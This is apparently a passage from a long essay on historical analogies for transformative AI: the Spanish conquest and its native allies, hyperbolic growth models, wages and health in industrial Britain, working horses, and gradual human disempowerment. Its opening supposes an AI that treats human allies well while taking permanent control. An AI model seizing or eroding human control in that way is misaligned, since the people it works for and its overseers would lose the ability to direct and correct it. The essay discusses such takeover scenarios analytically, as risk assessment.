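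Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards broke their treaties and imposed their rule on the peoples who had helped them, while *Competing Conquerors* maintains that those allies gained substantial long-term benefits. The Tlaxcalans were treated better than other native peoples and kept a favoured status, but after helping to defeat their powerful neighbour, the Aztecs, they came under Spanish rule. If catastrophe means permanent loss of control, an AI that treated its human allies this well could still cause one.

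### Failed expeditions and surviving peoples

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the winners, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. When asked about failed expeditions, he estimated that between six and a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes. Counting those parties along with Cortés's and Pizarro's, two of 8 to 14 expeditions succeeded, or 14% to 25%. Most of the failed expeditions never met an empire, however, so they are weak evidence of how often an empire could defeat invaders.

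Africa is the largest counterexample. Europeans traded along its coasts for centuries but conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, after quinine gave them some protection against malaria. Barnett sees this as further evidence that disease determined who could conquer whom. Kokotajlo thinks it helps his case, because if disease kept Europeans out, the delay does not show that their weapons and cunning were inadequate. On either reading, Europeans could not use their technological advantage to conquer the interior until they could survive there.

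The conquered peoples also outlived their empires. At first the Spaniards did not speak the local languages, so they governed through native nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Direct control took much longer, and one reader of Kokotajlo's talk dated the end of the last native rebellion in Mexico to 1933. Spain's new wealth depended on people who could farm, mine and pay tribute, so the conquerors had a reason to keep their subjects alive even while treating them brutally. The Spaniards also needed the same food, water and climate as the people they ruled. An AI that depended on human workers would have a similar reason to preserve them, but it would not physically need an environment in which humans can live.

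## Farming, industry and the acceleration of economic growth

People who expect AI to have enormous effects often cite farming and industry, which multiplied what the world could produce, whereas the conquistadors took over wealth that other people had built up. For most of prehistory, the human population took more than 100,000 years to double. After farming spread, it doubled about once every thousand years, and by 1960 it was growing fast enough to double in 35 years. If growth has sped up this much before, another acceleration would continue an old pattern, and AI looks like a plausible cause.

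Some writers define transformative AI by comparison with these revolutions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) quote Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, under which AI is transformative if it brings about change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They consider this a very high bar. Electricity and the combustion engine changed daily life, but in their view neither altered civilisation as deeply as farming did, or improved measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution as a whole.

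### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a rate r, then after t years it has reached

N = N₀ × e^(rt)

If a population grows at a constant rate r, its doubling time is always about 0.69 / r. At 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years whether it starts at a million or a billion.

In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with size. If the growth rate is proportional to N, a population that has doubled also grows twice as fast, and the formula becomes

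N = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is a fixed future date. The population doubles each time the years left until T fall by half. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after it 16, then 8, then 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years, so N is infinite at T.

No real population or economy can become infinite, so growth that has historically followed a hyperbola must leave the curve before T, but the curve doesn't show when or why this will happen.

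### The equation that ended in November 2026

The best-known hyperbola of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from a contrast between people and other animals. Crowded animals compete for food, so their growth slows. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The three fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

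N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, since the fitted date could be wrong by five and a half years either way.

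In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives 2.8 billion people. In 2020, only 6.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives about 27 billion. The table compares the formula's results with the population series that the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and with modern figures for 2000 and 2020.

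| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 190 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

The forecast held up well for three decades. Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the responses to it, lists a 1987 item in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between publication and the predicted end. Shendruk (2026) finds in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula was right only until the 1990s.

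But growth had begun to depart from the formula long before the change was visible in the total population. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the peak in 1963, at just over 2% a year. The formula implies a rate of about 1.6% for that year and 2.7% for 1990, by which time the true rate had fallen below 2%. Rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s had pushed the population above the formula's prediction, and the slowdown took thirty years to close the gap. A curve can therefore keep matching the size of a population or an economy well after the process driving its growth has changed.

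The change was a fall in births. Our World in Data's *Global fertility has halved* reports that the average woman had more than five children until 1965 and now has fewer than 2.5. It attributes the fall mainly to women's education and paid work, lower child mortality, and the rising cost of raising children. Cohen criticises von Foerster for making no allowance for people choosing smaller families.

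This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that society would need to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family, and discussed taxes and laws that might do it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, considers the forecast tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected some such check on population growth. The birth rate did fall by about half, though mostly because parents wanted fewer children.

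Some of the acceleration before 1963 may not have been part of a lasting trend. When medicine and sanitation improve, deaths usually fall well before births do, and the population surges in between. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) notes that every society that has gone through this surge has so far done so only once. Thomas Malthus, writing as Britain's surge began, mistook it for a permanent tendency. A curve fitted in 1960, when much of the world was in the middle of the same surge, could reflect the same mistake.

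The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak as early as 2056 and calculate that world fertility has already dropped below the level that replaces each generation (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

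### More people, more ideas

The failure of the forecast leaves open why growth followed a hyperbola even roughly for so long. Kremer offered an explanation that combines two assumptions. The first is that ideas can be shared without being used up. Designing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will copy it or a million, and a larger population contains more people who might think of one. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, then

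growth rate of technology = g × population

where g measures how inventive the average person is. The second assumption comes from Malthus. Before modern times, people who had food to spare raised more children until the surplus was gone, so better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. If land accounts for a third of the value of what farmers produce, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Together the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's hyperbola with a cause attached.

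Kremer's population series runs from one million BC, when he estimates there were 125,000 people, to 1990. The growth rate rises with population over most of this span. However, the population did not grow in the thirteenth century, which included the Mongol invasions, and it shrank in the fourteenth with the Black Death.

He also looked for a test that did not depend on a single curve. When the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, they cut off several populations from one another for thousands of years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger isolated regions should have advanced faster, and they did. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania, the people had died out. This is better evidence of a mechanism than a well-fitting curve, but it comes from only five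 regions, and the Old World differed in more than size because it also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

Kremer could also explain the slowdown after 1960. When technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and if richer people prefer fewer children, population growth eventually falls. In this version of the loop, a larger population still produces more ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to more people.

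The theory's implications for the future depend heavily on whether technology becomes harder to improve as it advances. Kremer's simplest equation assumes that a fixed number of inventors can improve technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones thought it more plausible that each further percentage gain becomes harder to achieve. In that case, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth, and steady progress requires ever more researchers. If the population shrinks, progress in standard models of this type eventually fades out.

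### Hanson's growth modes

World output is another measure of acceleration, and it kept growing after the link between ideas and births had broken. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The trend then reversed, with the next doubling taking 20 years and the one after that even longer.

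The economist Robin Hanson thought that such a history might consist of a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, which he called growth modes, with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in 1998 and revised in 2000, he fitted several models to estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred model has three economic modes, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

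| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150-fold |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years | 140-fold |

The date for industry is surprisingly late because the Industrial Revolution spread so slowly from Britain to the rest of the world that the model treats the past two centuries as one long transition.

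Hanson then asked what would happen if the next jump resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. His other main model, which adds four exponential terms together, gives a range of about 18 days to four years. Estimates also differ between versions of the work. A message announcing *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range of one month to four years, and another abstract of the growth-modes paper refers to a doubling time in days.

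The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996 under Hanson's preferred model, before he revised the paper. The same assumption, applied to the earlier modes in the four-term model, gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. World growth also has not moved towards the 6.3-year doubling time that the preferred model assigns to mature industry, which would require growth of about 11% a year.

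These results rest on two economic transitions and a third from biology that Hanson says isn't directly comparable. The two economic cases show that the world economy can shift to growth more than a hundred times faster, but they are too few to support a base rate. The figures of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks are close because they come from so few data points.

Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It could then exist for a long time as a small, fast-growing sector before it changed the economy as a whole. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number roughly every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But he adds that most fast-growing sectors slow down as the size of the surrounding economy begins to limit them. One would therefore expect rapid growth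 in the AI industry both before a new growth mode and in an ordinary boom.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Hanson's modes and Kremer's hyperbola describe much the same data, but Kremer's single accelerating curve implies that the recent slowdown is an interruption. Hanson's series of separate jumps implies that the growth rate can stay level for a very long time and that the next jump, if there is one, will need its own cause. In principle, the figures for the ancient world should be enough to determine which is right.

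Nobody counted the world's population in ancient times, and the standard estimates share a source. Kremer took most of his figures for before 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, the other standard source, also relied heavily on this atlas for all his estimates before 1500. Bradford DeLong (1998) built his series for world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson built on DeLong's series. Agreement among these sources is therefore not independent confirmation. The early output figures also depend mostly on the population figures, since DeLong inferred ancient incomes from how fast populations grew.

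Population estimates for the Roman period could easily be wrong by enough to make the growth rates before and after it meaningless. Kremer's table shows the population rising from 170 million in the year 1 to 265 million in the year 1000, but if the first number should be 265 million, the population did not grow at all in that time. Von Foerster's formula gives only 95 million for the year 1, although he and his colleagues reported a typical error of about 7% against the estimates they had gathered.

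In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel compared the usual series with newer archaeological data. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. He thinks we can be confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that we know almost nothing about its pattern before then. A few distinct jumps would fit the evidence as well as a smooth curve. The industrial jump also came with many other changes, such as the growth of cities and smaller families, which makes it look like a break with the past.

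This criticism removes evidence from both sides. The slow growth of the first thousand years AD was one of the clearer signs against a smooth acceleration, and the evidence for it comes from the same doubtful figures.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, also from 2020, is the most careful attempt to fit a single curve. Most earlier work drew a line through the data and treated deviations from it as errors. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so a lucky century leaves the economy larger and affects all later growth. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, his model gave a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, which he did not take literally. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades, as one would expect if the Industrial Revolution had been a separate jump.

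A commenter on Garfinkel's post, apparently Roodman, conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to an informal debate. He also explained that a good fit proves little when a model consists of a curve plus unexplained errors. Any curve will then fit, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. A real test has to specify in advance how large the errors should be and how each is related to the next.

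The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a different doubt about acceleration, one that applies partly to his own work. In his essay *2006*, named after its year, he listed the great turning points of history and found that each gap was about half as long as the one before, so that the gaps shrink to nothing around 2040. Modern humans left Africa 512 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, farming began 128 lifetimes before it, and printing spread in Europe about eight lifetimes before it.

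He then suggested that the pattern may come from how people remember. Individuals and history books may give as much space to the last decade as to the century before it, or to the millennium before that. Important events would then seem to become more frequent towards the present, whatever date people looked back from, which might explain why there have always been plenty of people predicting the end. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, admitted that he wanted to live to see the end point and might have picked events to fit that wish.

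His explanation is a strong objection to any argument that relies on a list of milestones, because someone has to choose the milestones. It is a much weaker objection to Kremer or Hanson, because memory can't account for the growth of the world's population from a few million to eight billion. Memory could still affect which years have estimates. Kremer's table has only two entries for the 700,000 years after one million BC, but one for every decade after 1920.

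### Could AI restart the acceleration?

If Kremer was right about ideas, growth stopped accelerating because people no longer turn extra income into extra children, and so into extra inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could turn money directly into researchers. A richer economy could buy more computers, run more AI scientists on them, and use their discoveries to become richer still. Each step would take months or years, whereas raising a child takes two decades.

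This argument relies on how ideas and output affect each other today, so it doesn't need the ancient data to be accurate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI economists who later wrote with Barnett against predictions of doom, examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found three reasons why it might: output could more than double when machines and AI workers both double, the number of AI workers could rise very quickly, and rapid automation would raise output sharply while it lasted. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

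The objection about bottlenecks can be put in numbers. Suppose that a product takes ten hours of work, and that AI takes over nine of them at no cost. One hour of human work remains, so the same workforce can make ten times as much and no more, however fast the AI becomes. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − s)

At 50% automation output can at most double, and at 99% it can rise at most a hundredfold. This limit disappears only when AI can do everything, and land, energy and raw materials may then limit output instead. The calculation assumes that people can't change the product to avoid the work AI can't do, but they often can.

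Much of the disagreement among economists stems from different assumptions about this share. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the US economy by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He based this on the small share of tasks that studies of early language models suggested AI could do profitably. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes instead that AI can do all economically valuable work. Output then grows along with computing power, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. The two papers describe different kinds of AI, so they do not contradict each other. Acemoglu's figure deserves little weight as a long-run forecast for anyone who thinks today's systems are on the way to the kind Restrepo describes.

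AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the acceleration of the distant past or on the stagnation since about 1970. Neither is a good guide to an economy in which machines do research. But the historical record shows that growth rates can change, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who rules out a large change only because growth has been steady in living memory.

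### From fast growth to catastrophe

Even if AI were certain to double the economy every few weeks, an argument that it would be catastrophic would still have to explain why that growth would harm people. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, take explosive growth seriously but reject the prediction that AI will destroy humanity.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out an argument that AI deserves unusual attention. Advanced AI will probably change the world more than other developments, so it is more likely to alter humanity's long-term course. Developments that matter more are usually more worth influencing, and people seem able to influence this one.

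This is a sensible conclusion about priorities, but it would hold equally if AI were certain to do good, since people would still want to make a very good outcome better. Garfinkel, whose earlier talk AI Impacts cites, stressed that the argument also depends on people being able to steer the effects, which may not have been possible in the Industrial Revolution. Ngo guesses that steering will be easier this time because a faster transition will leave power in fewer hands. But concentrated power is also easier to misuse.

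AI Impacts lists further weaknesses. The size of a "development" depends on what one counts as a single thing, so AI looks bigger than a new algorithm partly because it includes thousands of algorithms. A rule that helps people avoid agonising over which jam to buy may not help them choose between AI and, say, better political institutions, since both are huge and one person's influence on either is tiny.

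A stronger version of the argument is that if a technology could have very large effects, they may be very bad as well as very good. Suppose that the net effect of a new technology follows a bell curve with an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that anything below −3 counts as a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 30,000. If every possible effect becomes three times as large, the chance rises to 2.3%, and at ten times as large it rises to nearly 10%. The technology is still good on average, and the spread of its effects is no larger in proportion to that average, but catastrophe is more likely because the threshold for it has not changed.

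So large impacts do raise the chance of large harms, provided that harms grow in step with benefits. But the numbers are invented, and the chance can never exceed the 16% probability that the technology does more harm than good, so scale alone can't make a catastrophe likely. Growth may also reduce harm by paying for vaccines, flood defences and safety research. And large harm does not require large growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare without doing much for the economy.

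The harms of a growth explosion would be harder to avoid because the changes would come quickly and people could not undo them. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would double about a hundred times between one presidential election and the next, and a law written for the old economy would be out of date before it took effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat irreversibility as the common element in all transformative change and point out that trying to do without electricity today would probably kill great numbers of people. A society that came to depend as heavily on AI would have to live with the mistakes it had made along the way.

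The two earlier leaps, farming and industry, did not end in catastrophe for humanity as a whole. The population grew enormously after both, although industrialisation brought hardship to many who lived through it. But farming was a disaster for many who did not adopt it. Hunter-gatherers once lived on nearly all the habitable land on Earth and now occupy very little of it.

Hanson's model gives a reason for the difference. In his fit, farming mostly replaced hunting, because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry mostly complemented farming, since better farms freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farms. These estimates depend on the same weak data as the rest of his model, but the distinction is useful for thinking about AI. AI that makes human workers more productive would affect them as industry affected farmers, while AI that does all their work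 more cheaply, as in Restrepo's model, would affect them as farming affected hunters. Hunters could take up farming, and some did, but in Restrepo's case people would have no new work to turn to.

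## Harm and adaptation during the Industrial Revolution

People who expect humanity to cope with AI have a strong precedent in the Industrial Revolution. It changed how people worked, travelled and fought more than anything since the beginning of farming, yet population and output per person have both grown many times over since 1800. The share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from roughly four in ten two centuries ago to fewer than one in twenty today.

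*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares seven upheavals, including the printing press, the Black Death, industrialisation and nuclear weapons. Makrehchi concludes that none was a true singularity, a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working. Each eventually became governable as societies developed new norms and institutions. Makrehchi expects the typical effects of AI to follow this pattern but allows that its most extreme risks might not.

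His list also includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he describes as absorbed by evolving states and markets. Yet its epidemics probably killed most Native Americans. So humanity as a whole can absorb a change that kills most of a population. For industrial Britain, the records are good enough to estimate the harm the transition caused.

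### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels had a point. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Between 1800 and 1830 real wages did not grow. From 1840 to 1900 they grew faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%. By 1900, when few people who had started work in 1800 were still alive, real wages had nearly caught up, at about 2.5 times their 1780 level compared with about 2.8 times for output per worker.

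Allen's explanation is that the new machines made capital more valuable. The rate of profit rose from around 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Factory owners invested much of their profit in more machines, and once they had built up enough capital, further growth also raised wages. In this model the inequality was part of the growth process, because profits paid for the investment that later benefited workers. Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the stagnation without these events, so they aren't needed to explain it, though they could still have made it worse.

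In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeats the comparison with newer estimates of national output and finds a much smaller gap. He lists several rival wage series, including one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, both of which show much faster growth. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either to Charles Feinstein's older wage data.

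| Measure | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Allen and Crafts also disagree about how much of the national income went to workers. Labour's share can be written as

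labour's share = real wage / output per worker

If wages rise by 12% and output per worker by 46%, labour's share falls by nearly a quarter (1.12 / 1.46 = 0.77). Crafts objects that this calculation should measure wages against the price of what workers produce, not what they buy. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while cloth becomes a fifth cheaper. The weaver can buy no more bread, but the mill owner now pays wages worth 25% more cloth. Measured this way, labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landowners.

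Crafts adds that Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had in the seventy years before. He estimates that such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the pre-industrial economy, so a small rise was quite a good result. He concludes that economists who want a precedent for technology that sharply reduces labour's share "must look elsewhere".

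His figures weaken the claim that factory owners took nearly all the gains, but they do not much change the account of daily life, since even in his data real earnings rose by only about 12% in the fifty years to 1820.

### Deadly towns and slow reforms

Wages don't measure the damage to health. In the early 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was 45 years in mostly rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Most of the difference came from the deaths of infants and young children, so people who survived childhood in Liverpool usually lived well past 26. Towns had been unhealthy long before factories, but industry drew far more people into them than their wells and drains could serve. Life expectancy in England as a whole stayed at around 40 from the 1820s until about 1870.

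Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802 but appointed no paid inspectors to enforce it. In 1833 it banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created four inspectors for the whole country. Women and teenagers in the mills won a ten-hour day in 1847. The Public Health Act of 1848 let towns set up health boards but compelled few to, and Parliament made basic sanitation a general duty only in the 1860s and 1870s. Effective protection arrived two or three generations after the first mills.

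Makrehchi would treat AI as a continuation of earlier technological change if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, and as a break if it overwhelms them within months. Industrial Britain took decades to adapt, but steam power also took decades to spread, and Parliament could learn from one law before it wrote the next. If AI changes work in a few years, institutions that adapt no faster than Victorian ones would leave a much larger share of the harm unaddressed.

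### Harari's failed experiments

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes harms far beyond Britain. He argues that nobody knew how to build an industrial society, so people had to experiment, and that imperialism, totalitarianism and the world wars were failed experiments. Industrial economies needed foreign markets and raw materials, and imperialists believed that only an empire could supply them. According to a passage quoted in *Democrats vs dictators* (Gibson, 2024), it took "more than a century of misery" before most people saw that there were better ways.

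Harari fears that AI will repeat this history on a larger scale. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, an interview by Edwards (2024) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he said that the few countries that industrialised first conquered or dominated the rest of the world within decades. Most other countries had not understood what steam engines and telegraphs would mean for them. Only a few countries now lead in AI, and he expects the rest to face exploitation if that continues.

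The obvious objection is that these disasters had other causes. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands built empires with sailing ships, long before there were factories. Most Russians were still peasants when the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. Explanations of the First World War usually centre on alliances, nationalism and the decisions of a few governments in the summer of 1914. Switzerland industrialised early, but it had no colonies, never became a dictatorship and fought in neither world war.

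These examples show that industry does not make such disasters inevitable. Harari can accept that, since his complaint is that better ways existed and people took too long to find them. But his argument holds only if industry made the disasters possible, or much worse, and there is fairly good evidence that it did. Steamships and machine guns helped a few states dominate distant continents, and the Soviet and Nazi governments used newspapers and radio to control populations on a scale earlier autocrats could not manage. The Second World War killed 70 million people or more, around 3% of everyone alive, and would have been impossible without factories.

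The word "experiment" is harder to defend, because nobody started the First World War to learn how to run an industrial economy. More accurately, industry gave governments new powers before they had learned to restrain their use. The same could happen with AI, even if it always did what its owners wanted.

### Why employers still needed people

Workers in early industrial Britain owned little, and most had no vote, but they had leverage because mills could not run without them. Strikes cost employers money, and as firms built more machines, they had to compete for people to operate them. Governments also needed workers as taxpayers and soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and most women over 30 in 1918, after a war that had depended on mass armies and munitions factories.

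This need for labour does not explain every reform. Children in the mills had the least bargaining power, yet Parliament protected them before other workers. Some reformers acted out of religious conviction, and others feared unrest. People with power sometimes help those without it, but in Britain they took decades to do so effectively, and the large, lasting rise in living standards came when demand for labour was growing.

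Using the Industrial Revolution to predict a good outcome from AI requires assuming that the economy will still need human work. Steam engines replaced muscles and left people with jobs that needed hands, eyes and judgment. An AI that could do those jobs more cheaply would take away the advantage that nineteenth-century workers had, as industrialisation itself did for one group of workers.

### The working horse

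*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) explains that James Watt used "horsepower" to sell his steam engines because mine owners and millers already knew what a team of horses could do. The number of working horses kept growing for more than a century afterwards, as railways carried goods between towns and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The number fell once trucks and tractors became cheap.

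| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1915 | About 26 million |
| 1930 | About 19 million |
| 1950 | About 8 million |
| 1960 | About 3 million |

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to these horses in the early 1980s, and Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, took up the comparison in his 2025 essay *Horses*. Jones's main point is that engines improved steadily for two centuries with no noticeable effect on horses, which then disappeared quickly. Suppose a horse costs $10 a day, and an engine that does the same work costs $40 but halves in price every decade. After twenty years the engine becomes the cheaper choice, and every farmer has a reason to switch at the same time. Jones sees a similar pattern in computer chess, where programs went from usually losing to grandmasters to usually beating them within about ten years. He also says that within six months,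 Anthropic's AI, Claude, took over 80% of the questions that new colleagues used to ask him.

Jones writes that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. In the table, the number of horses falls by nearly 60% over those years, and the full decline of almost 90% takes from 1915 to 1960. His point still holds, because 45 years is short compared with the two centuries in which engines had been improving.

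Economists usually answer that people, unlike horses, can move to new tasks, own property and vote. The point about new tasks has the best support, since millions of people left farms for factories and later factories for offices. A horse had little to offer except its strength. DeLong also compares workers to coal, which is more hopeful. As steam engines came to burn less coal for the same work, people found so many new uses for them that demand for coal rose. AI could likewise make some workers more valuable and others redundant, so people can be horses, coal and "a thousand other things". This forecast is sensible if AI does some jobs and not others, but it is less reassuring if AI can also learn each new task as soon as it appears.

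People's property and votes would still matter in that case. Horses owned nothing and depended entirely on what their owners wanted. In 1822, eleven years before it created the factory inspectors, the British Parliament made it an offence to treat horses and cattle cruelly, but the law did nothing for horses that nobody needed any more. People could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money, but many own very little, so they would depend entirely on the state.

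The horse comparison also gives little reason to fear extinction. Horses became rarer because their owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses still survived, and the United States now has several million, kept mostly for riding and sport. They lost their place in the economy, but they had never had any say over their own future.

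### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future in a similar way, without any AI seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot operate without human workers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, mutinies and falling tax revenue. If AI does the work, collects the taxes and staffs the police, that risk largely disappears.

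Kulveit and colleagues trace this process through three parts of society. In the economy, firms replace workers with AI and later hand over management decisions too. In culture, AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch. The state's bureaucracy comes to run efficiently on AI but leaves citizens no real part in governing. When people lose influence in one area, resistance becomes harder in the others. People with no wages have less money to fund campaigns, for example, and a government that relies on AI companies for its revenue has a reason to side with those companies. Each step may look reasonable to whoever takes it, because a firm or a country that refuses to use AI falls behind its rivals.

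*Why Do We Need Social Singularity?* and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticise the argument in different ways. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people might no longer earn wages but argues that they would still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments can tax those wages. The likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a small elite in charge, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to stop a process that threatened them, and honest AI advisers could warn them of it. The essay guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though AIs do what they are told, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration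 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that no human would keep any power, but not very reassuring to anyone outside the elite. Owning capital also protects people less well once they have no other income. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the courts and the state to protect them. The essay grants that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI would remove this constraint.

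David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Position*, uses industrial Britain to question whether ownership is enough. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Crafts's estimates support him, since they show profits gaining a larger share of national income at the expense of rents. But Allen reports that the real rent of land rose slowly until the late nineteenth century, so landowners fell behind mainly because others grew rich faster. If shareholders fared as the landowners did after AI took over most work, they would keep a comfortable income but lose much of their influence.

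The other criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in history people have also organised against changes that harmed them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. Fear of AI could itself provoke a major conflict before the most advanced systems exist, even if that fear is unfounded.

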